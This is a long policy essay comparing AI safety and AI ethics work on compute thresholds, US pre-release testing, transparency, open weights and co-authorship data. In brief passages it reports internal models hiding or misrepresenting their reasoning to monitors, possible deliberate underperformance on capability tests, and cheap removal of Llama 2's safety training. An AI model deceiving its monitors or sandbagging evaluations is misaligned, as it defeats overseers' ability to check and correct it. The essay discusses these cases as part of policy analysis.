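The gap matters more if the most capable models stay inside the companies that build them. In November 2026, Madison Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

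Her sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to pressure their employers, but neither company's reply denied that the stronger models existed. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal models also do important work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

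A company that withholds a dangerous model from customers may protect the public from misuse, but most rules on use won't apply to the model while no employer is choosing staff with it and no agency is ranking claims with it. The developer may still be using it to write software, run experiments and help train its successor. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. If the company used the model to screen its own job applicants, the rules on hiring would apply, even though this is probably less dangerous than the development work.

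Lawmakers could close part of the gap without giving up rules on use. They could add AI research by AI agents to the list of high-risk uses and require monitoring wherever it takes place. SB 53's summaries of internal risk are a small step towards this. But a law on internal research would be harder to enforce because it needs inspectors with access to private laboratories, while a claimant who has lost benefits can at least file a complaint.

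Military use is a separate gap that legislators left deliberately. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not affect the use of AI in targeting that Amnesty International and others want to end. In other cases, the Act still applies when a model is put to a new purpose. Jordan Mills notes that a firm that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of the system's maker.

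### Efficient models and the compute threshold

Regulators chose training computation because it was the best simple indicator of what a model could do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) observed that developers were reaching higher capabilities through larger training runs, and that many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, could do harm as well as good. Developers can also estimate the computation before training begins, when they can still take precautions. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, similarly recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement.

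Training computation has become a less reliable clue to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* explains that when legislators drafted the AI Act, 90% to 99% of a model's training computation went into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. More computation at that stage consistently produced a stronger model. Developers now produce much of a model's ability in other ways, such as reinforcement learning or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A distilled model can take little computation to train and still have some of the large model's skill.

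In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So SB 53's threshold, which legislators meant for the most capable models, was too high to cover several of them.

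Anthropic clarified that its figures included training after the pretraining stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, cautioned that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. Nesov guessed that one of them had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, and slightly more efficient training would bring it below the threshold.

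Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though outsiders can't check the comparison while the other companies keep their figures secret.

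A lower threshold has a drawback too, because the number of models it covers could become large. In 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, complained that a bill drafted by Anthropic with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

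Sacks and McCandlish can both be right. More ordinary companies will pass any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. But more efficient training will also let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A minimum revenue like California's would exempt most startups, along with any small company that managed to train a dangerous model cheaply.

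Efficiency is an even bigger problem for proposed treaties that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less computation than the negotiators assumed, a secret project can be smaller and easier to hide. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that a pause under one such plan could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Unlike a count of operations, this would reflect better pretraining methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea but showed why loss alone isn't enough. In the figures summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's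 index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Test conditions varied, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is hard to dismiss.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic had both partly blamed such training for their agents' harmful behaviour in 2026, so a badly chosen limit might make models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

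### Tested capability and de facto licensing

Testing what a model can do avoids the guesswork about computation. The United States has been trying this approach since summer 2026, in a form that nobody in either community had asked for.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review in which developers would give the government access to leading models 30 days before release. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Over the next two months, government oversight looked less voluntary. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under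 pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

In July CNBC reported that officials had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC story. The administration completed its framework in early August but did not publish it.

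In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system", meaning that the law does not require a licence but nobody dares to go without one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Industry executives' comments to the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar) support this description. They said that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards.

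Ramkumar reports that the framework was likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. It exempts open-weight models made by American companies, although nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it makes little sense as protection against hackers.

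An ordinary licence comes with published conditions and usually a right of appeal. Conner lists basic questions left open by the framework's secrecy, including which models it covers and whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The benchmark used to decide whether a model is covered is classified, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help hackers and let developers train models to pass it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of computation or capability, so developers at least know whether they are under review.

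The framework does little for either group of campaigners. It measures hacking ability, so it doesn't protect against the discrimination and surveillance that concern ethics campaigners. It provides a check on release, but the accidents that alarmed safety campaigners in 2026 happened during training and testing. Its definition would also exclude a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was only average at hacking.

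Any rule based on tests also depends on the model showing what it can do. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Such a model might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills. A count of operations is a cruder measure, but the model can't influence it.

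### Can either kind of limit do the other's work?

Limits on use could, in principle, slow development by reducing the revenue that funds it. The effect is probably small for the uses that ethics campaigners most want to ban. Many of those systems run on decades-old statistical methods, so a ban would take revenue from the firms that sell fraud scores rather than from frontier laboratories. If a ban did take 5% of a frontier developer's revenue, and that revenue was doubling every year, the developer would make up the loss in about four weeks.

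Much broader limits, on all AI in hospitals, schools and offices, could reduce investment in training, because investors fund it in the hope of selling to those customers. There is no reliable evidence on the size of this effect. The AI Act is a poor test so far, because most of its limits on high-risk uses have not taken effect. A limit on release is likely to reduce revenue sooner. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed releasing its latest tools while the administration finished its framework. But a delay to sales doesn't necessarily delay research, and the company can keep using the model itself.

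Limits on development affect misuse more directly. A halt to frontier training could prevent some future cyberattacks and weapons projects, but existing models would stay in use, and users may find new ways to get more out of them.

We can't use OpenAI's and Anthropic's short pauses in 2026 to measure how much misuse a development limit would prevent, because rivals kept working and the two companies kept selling their public models throughout. A useful test would have to compare attacks over a longer period with an estimate of what the unbuilt model would have made possible, and that estimate would be mostly guesswork.

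### Regulate the company, or rely on older law?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The advantage is that a company stays covered when it trains a model more efficiently or decides not to release it. SB 53's revenue minimum is a small step in this direction, but the law still applies only to developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

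A more ambitious version would limit how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which activities should count towards that limit in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research and serving customers, so they exempt some of that work. They accept that their definition will wrongly count some harmless activities, because they think missing dangerous ones would be worse. Their limit would cover the internal model that most other rules miss, but they recognise that it would also give companies a strong reason to relabel their research.

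Herbosch would build on existing law. He rejects the choice between promoting innovation and protecting safety and ethics, so he treats the two communities' concerns together. He compares the AI Act with an American proposal to suspend state regulation of AI for ten years, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. In his view, both fail by their own standards. The Act's broad new duties don't make AI decisions easier to predict or explain, and suspending state rules leaves both businesses and injured people unsure of their legal position.

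He proposes instead a few procedural duties, such as good documentation and clear responsibility, attached to existing law on liability and discrimination. He expects these to bring most of the benefit while doing little to hinder innovation, and to work for both present and future systems.

This approach is promising for the fraud score. Discrimination law already gives a claimant grounds to complain, but the claimant usually lacks a record of how the agency reached its decision. The approach is less helpful against face recognition in the street, where the main objection is that everyone is tracked, and no single passer-by may have an injury to show a court. For the internal frontier model, it would give a victim like Hugging Face a clearer claim for damages, which might make a developer more careful. But a court awards damages only after the harm, which is too late for the irreversible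 failure that safety campaigners fear.

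## Do both communities want the same transparency?

Most rules on AI depend on disclosure, and both communities campaign for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in the two fields share a concern with transparency. But "transparency" covers at least five different things, and a company can provide one while withholding the others.

| What people call transparency | Who mostly asks for it | What it should make possible | Who receives it |
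|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of data and models | Ethics community | Choosing a suitable system and noticing bias early | Buyers, other developers, regulators, affected people |
| An explanation of one decision | Ethics community | Correcting an error or appealing | The person affected |
| Access for outside auditors | Both | Checking the developer's claims | Auditors, who may have to keep some findings private |
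| Disclosure of dangerous capabilities and incidents | Safety community | Preparing defences, or stopping a release or training run | Governments, other developers, sometimes the public |
| Insight into a model's internal workings | Safety community | Detecting aims or knowledge that ordinary tests miss | Mostly researchers, often the developer's own |

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should first ask who will read a disclosure and what decision it will inform. It discusses a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse of the company's models, published to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats. One case in the report was a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The report exposed the kind of use that ethics campaigners want to end, but it was not designed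 to reach the people whose phones the system monitored.

### Datasheets and model cards

Ethics researchers designed the best-known forms of documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In their datasheet, a dataset's builders answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should use it for, who will maintain it, and how much they paid any crowdworkers. If the data is about people, the builders must also say whether those people consented and can later withdraw consent.

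Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset builders to read a datasheet's questions before collecting any data, while an awkward answer could still change the plan. For that reason, they did not want software to fill in datasheets automatically. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Its most important requirement was to report errors separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women, because an overall accuracy figure can hide failures like those that Gender Shades found. The paper includes a completed card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

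| Part of the card | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model | A neural network first trained to recognise faces, then adapted to label them as smiling or not |
| Intended uses | Adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding smiling photos, describing photos to blind people |
| Unsuitable use | Detecting emotions |
| Data | CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Measures | Four kinds of error rate, broken down by age and gender |
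| Results | Wrong "smiling" labels are much more common for older men, and the program misses more of men's real smiles than women's |
| Caveats | No results by race or skin type, and only two categories of gender |

A photo app company could reasonably conclude from this card that the program is good enough. An employer who wanted to monitor the mood of staff would learn that it is the wrong tool, but could still buy it, since a model card has no legal force of its own.

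Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but those people first need to know a model was involved. The card's accuracy also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this and also recommended outside audits.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Listing the intended uses of a general-purpose model is almost impossible, though it is easy for a smile detector. Frontier developers publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, which concentrate on what a model can do and how dangerous that makes it. These documents often rely on a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

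Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the two documents fit together. The company's framework sets two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached the first level but not the second, and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous version. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

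A model card helps a buyer decide whether a model suits a task. A system card is more useful for deciding whether a company should release the model, because the framework links each test result to a precaution. The system card covers bias, but no general test of bias can predict how the model would rank one welfare agency's claimants, so the agency would still need to test the model on its own cases.

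The main weakness of both documents is that the company writes them. A developer chooses its own danger levels, runs most of the tests and can later change the policy. In July, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported an outside review's finding that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Publication at least lets critics check what a company says. When Anthropic released its next model in November, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and complained that readers were "being gaslit" about one of the risks from autonomous AI.

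### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much the developers of general-purpose models make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects.

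The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The scores by topic are more revealing than the totals, particularly for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose work most worries safety campaigners.

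| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and contents of the data | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks and tests for them | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 37% |

Both companies scored well above average on the subjects that system cards cover and below average on those that datasheets cover. They disclosed much more of what safety researchers ask for than of what ethics researchers ask for. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason developers say little about data is that several face copyright lawsuits, and details of their training data could help the plaintiffs. Figures on computing power fit the pattern less neatly, because safety campaigners also need them to know which models exceed a compute threshold.

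The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Better evidence of a decline is that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, also stopped publishing computing, energy and emissions figures that it had disclosed the year before.

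A high score is evidence only of disclosure. IBM could score 95 with an unfair or unsafe model, as long as it published the details. Outside audits are therefore important, but only five of the 13 companies in the index named the outsiders they had hired to assess risks, and only IBM published enough for others to repeat its own risk tests.

Ethics auditors have usually needed less cooperation from companies than safety auditors. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial face software without the sellers' permission, and ProPublica got COMPAS scores from a public authority. Outsiders can't test an unreleased frontier model without the developer's consent. METR needed Anthropic's consent to study the company's internal research, and Anthropic then removed much of the best evidence from the published version. A legal right of access for qualified auditors would help both communities, though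 ethics auditors would want to publish their findings and safety auditors would sometimes have good reason not to.

### Why was I refused, and what is the model doing?

The two communities also use similar words for different kinds of understanding. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes transparency in ethics research as making automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. Interpretability in safety research means examining the hidden mechanisms of a model. Both address the difficulty of understanding modern AI systems.

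Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 points and refuses an applicant who scores 570. The lender explains that a missed payment lowered the score by 40 points. The applicant uses a bank statement to prove that the payment arrived on time, and gets the loan with a corrected score of 610. The explanation was useful only because it identified something the applicant could check and someone at the lender had the power to change the result. The applicant didn't need to understand the rest of the scoring system. People in Idaho who lost disability assistance wanted this kind of explanation when officials told them that the formula was a trade secret.

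Safety researchers want to know what a model might do in situations that have not come up yet. One approach is to look for a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to an idea such as "this is only a test", then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This could have been useful with Mythos 5, which continued to treat the live internet as a simulation. A correct explanation of one past action would be much less useful, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only under other conditions.

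Some techniques are useful to both communities. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model card could include results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a human concept, such as stripes in a picture, influences a model's output. An ethics auditor could use such a method to check whether a person's apparent gender affects a hiring tool's output, and a safety researcher could use it to look for signs that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

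Even with a perfect account of the model's mechanisms, the applicant would not know why the lender set the bar at 600, or whether it is fair, or even legal, to count their postcode. Those questions are about the lender's choices, so nobody can answer them by studying the model alone.

The two kinds of understanding become harder to separate when a language model both makes a decision and writes the reasons for it. The reasons may be clear and polite but have little to do with what produced the result, like the misleading accounts that some internal models gave of their own reasoning. An applicant given such reasons could spend months disputing a factor that never affected the decision. The ethics community therefore needs the safety community's research to find out whether such an explanation is true.

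### Should developers publish a model's weights?

The demands described so far differ but are compatible, since a company could publish datasheets, explain its decisions, admit auditors and study its models' internal workings all at once. The two communities do conflict over open weights, because publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including people who want to misuse them. Safety researchers have generally been more worried about open release than ethics researchers, who have been more sympathetic to it.

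One argument for open weights is that they allow scrutiny. Researchers can test an open model without asking permission, study its internal workings, and keep using the same version after the developer has moved on. A second argument is that open weights widen access. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building, and a university in a poor country can adapt it to a local language. A third argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules.

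Open weights don't guarantee that outsiders can scrutinize a model properly. Stanford CRFM found that developers with open weights disclosed more on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Nobody can tell from the weights, which are billions of numbers, where the training data came from or who labelled it. Open data can reveal more. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The researchers could search it this way because it was public.

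The case against open weights starts from the fact that a developer cannot take them back. If a company discovers a serious danger in a model it runs on its own servers, it can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. None of those measures affects copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with a single graphics processor, for less than $200 per model. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

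Publishing a model's weights makes it very hard for a developer to keep stronger safeguards for some users than for others, since users could strip out or bypass them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model but differ in this way. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. However, this lets a private company decide which biologists may use one of the best research tools in the world, which is what advocates of openness fear.

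### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

OpenAI tried a compromise in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already built their own version in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

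Many researchers mocked OpenAI's caution as a publicity stunt, and the fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated now. Still, delaying the model's full release gave outsiders nine months to study how convincing its text was and how to detect it. Another group's copy of GPT-2 also showed that withholding a model works only until someone else can afford to build one.

The same problem exists in 2026 with far more capable models. The Next Web reported that the Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which The Rundown AI described as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. Open models therefore trail the best closed ones, and defenders benefit from the delay only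 if they use it to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has equally strong tools.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare a new open model with. In 2024 a group of researchers including Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or other existing tools. This is a sensible test for a single release, and GPT-2 would have passed it. It works less well for a series of releases, because if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one anybody could download, every release passes, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid that problem, though somebody would have to decide where to set it.

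### Who departs from the usual side?

Neither community is unanimous about open weights. Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed the fear of extinction as a ghost story, is also sceptical of open AI. She argued in 2023, with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, that publishing models does little to spread power while a few large companies still own the computing resources and data needed to build them. Campaigners against sexual deepfakes have another reason for doubt, because a victim can ask a company to block certain requests but has no one to ask when someone runs the image generator on their own computer.

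Some safety researchers favour openness because they need models to study. EleutherAI, which began as an online collective of volunteers, built open language models partly so that people outside the big laboratories could work on alignment. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, tried to copy GPT-2 as a student in 2019 but decided not to publish the result. He later defended EleutherAI's open releases as good for safety research, and after that became a prominent campaigner for halting the development of superintelligence.

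The conflict would be smaller if people separated openness from their reasons for wanting it. A closed developer can still document its data, let auditors examine the weights under supervision and explain decisions to the people affected. These measures would satisfy much of the demand for scrutiny without releasing the weights for anyone to misuse. But they would not make a hospital independent of its supplier or stop a few companies from controlling the technology. For most models, independence seems worth the risk of misuse. It is harder to justify for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because one release could do enormous damage that no later policy could reverse.

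### Secret government tests

The US government's framework for testing frontier models before release raises the opposite problem, secrecy. In August 2026 the administration would not say who had seen the finished document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

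Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group does not object to testing. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously for safety and security, but objects that officials are deciding who may release and use these models without disclosing the rules, the companies involved or the legal basis. He also points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that limited how people could use their technology, and a secret process would make it easier to do so again.

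The government first released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important documents, including the text of the framework and any record of the legal authority for it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the White House's cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the office found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

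The office cited three exemptions in the law, which broadly cover classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions. Safety researchers would accept the first as a reason to withhold the detailed hacking tests.

That reason does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could name the companies taking part, cite its legal authority and explain how a company can challenge a decision without revealing any test questions. Ethics campaigners ask at least this much of a welfare agency that scores claimants, and the framework does not provide it. Secrecy is a problem for safety campaigners too, because independent experts cannot tell whether the tests would detect a dangerous model.

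## How separate are the two communities?

The disagreements over disclosure and open weights don't settle how far apart the two communities are, because people can want different things from AI policy and still work together. Two teams have tried to measure the distance using published research. One mapped who writes papers with whom, and the other checked whether papers in each field discuss the other field at all. Both found a wide gap, but the best-known figure for it, 83.1%, supports a weaker claim than it appears to.

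### Who writes papers with whom?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller built a co-authorship network, in which each point is an author and a line joins any two authors who have written a paper together. They measured homophily, the share of lines that join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three focus on the ethics, fairness or security of AI. The study kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove those about other subjects, which left 6,442.

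The keywords also determined each paper's field. A paper's score was the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. Each author's score was calculated the same way from all their papers combined.

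Homophily, the tendency to collaborate within one's own field, was 83.1% among authors with at least two papers. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, homophily would be about 51%, so researchers strongly prefer to work with their own side.

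The labels are rough, however. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had sorted by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also accepted 41% and 56% of the papers they should have rejected. The language model was meant to remove these mistakes, but it only decided whether a paper stayed in the study. The keyword count still decided its side. The ethics list included "human-in-the-loop", for example, and the safety list included "explainability", so a paper about explaining loan refusals could look partly like safety research.

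### Half of the regular authors work on both

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 1,233 were purely safety, 1,003 were purely ethics, and 2,328 (51%) were mixed. Specialists could hardly account for four-fifths of all collaborations when they are fewer than half of the authors.

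The published percentages show that every link was counted as safety, ethics or a link between the two, with no third category for mixed authors. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety, there are 2.77 such links for every link between the two sides (73.5 ÷ 26.5). The same calculation for ethics gives 2.14. Together, that makes about 4.92 internal links for each link across, so 83.1% of all links are internal (4.92 ÷ 5.92), which exactly matches the published overall figure.

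The study probably assigned each mixed author to the side their keywords leaned towards. Leaving mixed authors out would not give this result, because it would remove every link between the two sides and make homophily 100%. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have a joint paper in the data.

On that reading, 83.1% of collaborations are between people who lean the same way, many of whom work on both subjects. For example, a collaboration between someone whose keywords are 60% safety and someone who works only on safety counts as within the safety community.

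Co-authors also resemble each other partly because they share papers. If two researchers have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper makes up half of each person's record, which pulls their scores together even if their other work has nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they had randomly shuffled the labels, and found the real one significantly more divided. But shuffling removes this automatic resemblance along with any real preference for similar collaborators, so the test can't separate the two. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the collaborator in question.

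A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. Homophily, the share of links that join papers from the same community, was 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so safety papers shared authors with ethics papers slightly more often than with one another.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

For each pair of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors linking them and noted who was on it. If the safety researcher has written with Ana, and Ana has written with the ethics researcher, the chain is two steps long.

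According to the abstract, about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim gives figures for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators were on 88.1% of the shortest chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Same network, labels shuffled | Same number of links each, redrawn at random |
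|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The middle column weakens the conclusion that the border between the fields depends unusually heavily on a few people. When the labels are shuffled, the "safety" and "ethics" authors are two arbitrary groups, but the chains between them run through the top 5% almost as often as with the real labels. Most of the concentration is therefore a feature of the whole network, because well-connected professors with many students link authors throughout it.

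*What holds AI safety together?* found a similar pattern within safety research alone. It mapped 200 safety papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest chains between others. Most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Since the safety community itself relies on a few go-betweens, relying on a few to connect it with the ethics community doesn't necessarily mean there is a schism.

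The two communities remain connected even without their 100 best-connected authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed those authors, the table still showed chains between the communities, 81.8% of which passed through the top 5%. The share passing through the top 1% fell to zero, which the blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, took to mean that the communities would be completely disconnected. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 authors was bound to remove them, and the share also fell to zero in the shuffled networks.

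The change in homophily is better evidence that the go-betweens matter. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400. The remaining researchers were more divided, but the two communities were still connected.

Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, so the two groups are further apart than they would be by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are on average slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, probably because the ethics field is itself scattered.

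### Do papers in one field discuss the other?

Researchers can take each other's work seriously without writing together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the contents of the papers. In October 2026 they published a revised analysis of 3,555 papers, split about equally between AI ethics and AI safety.

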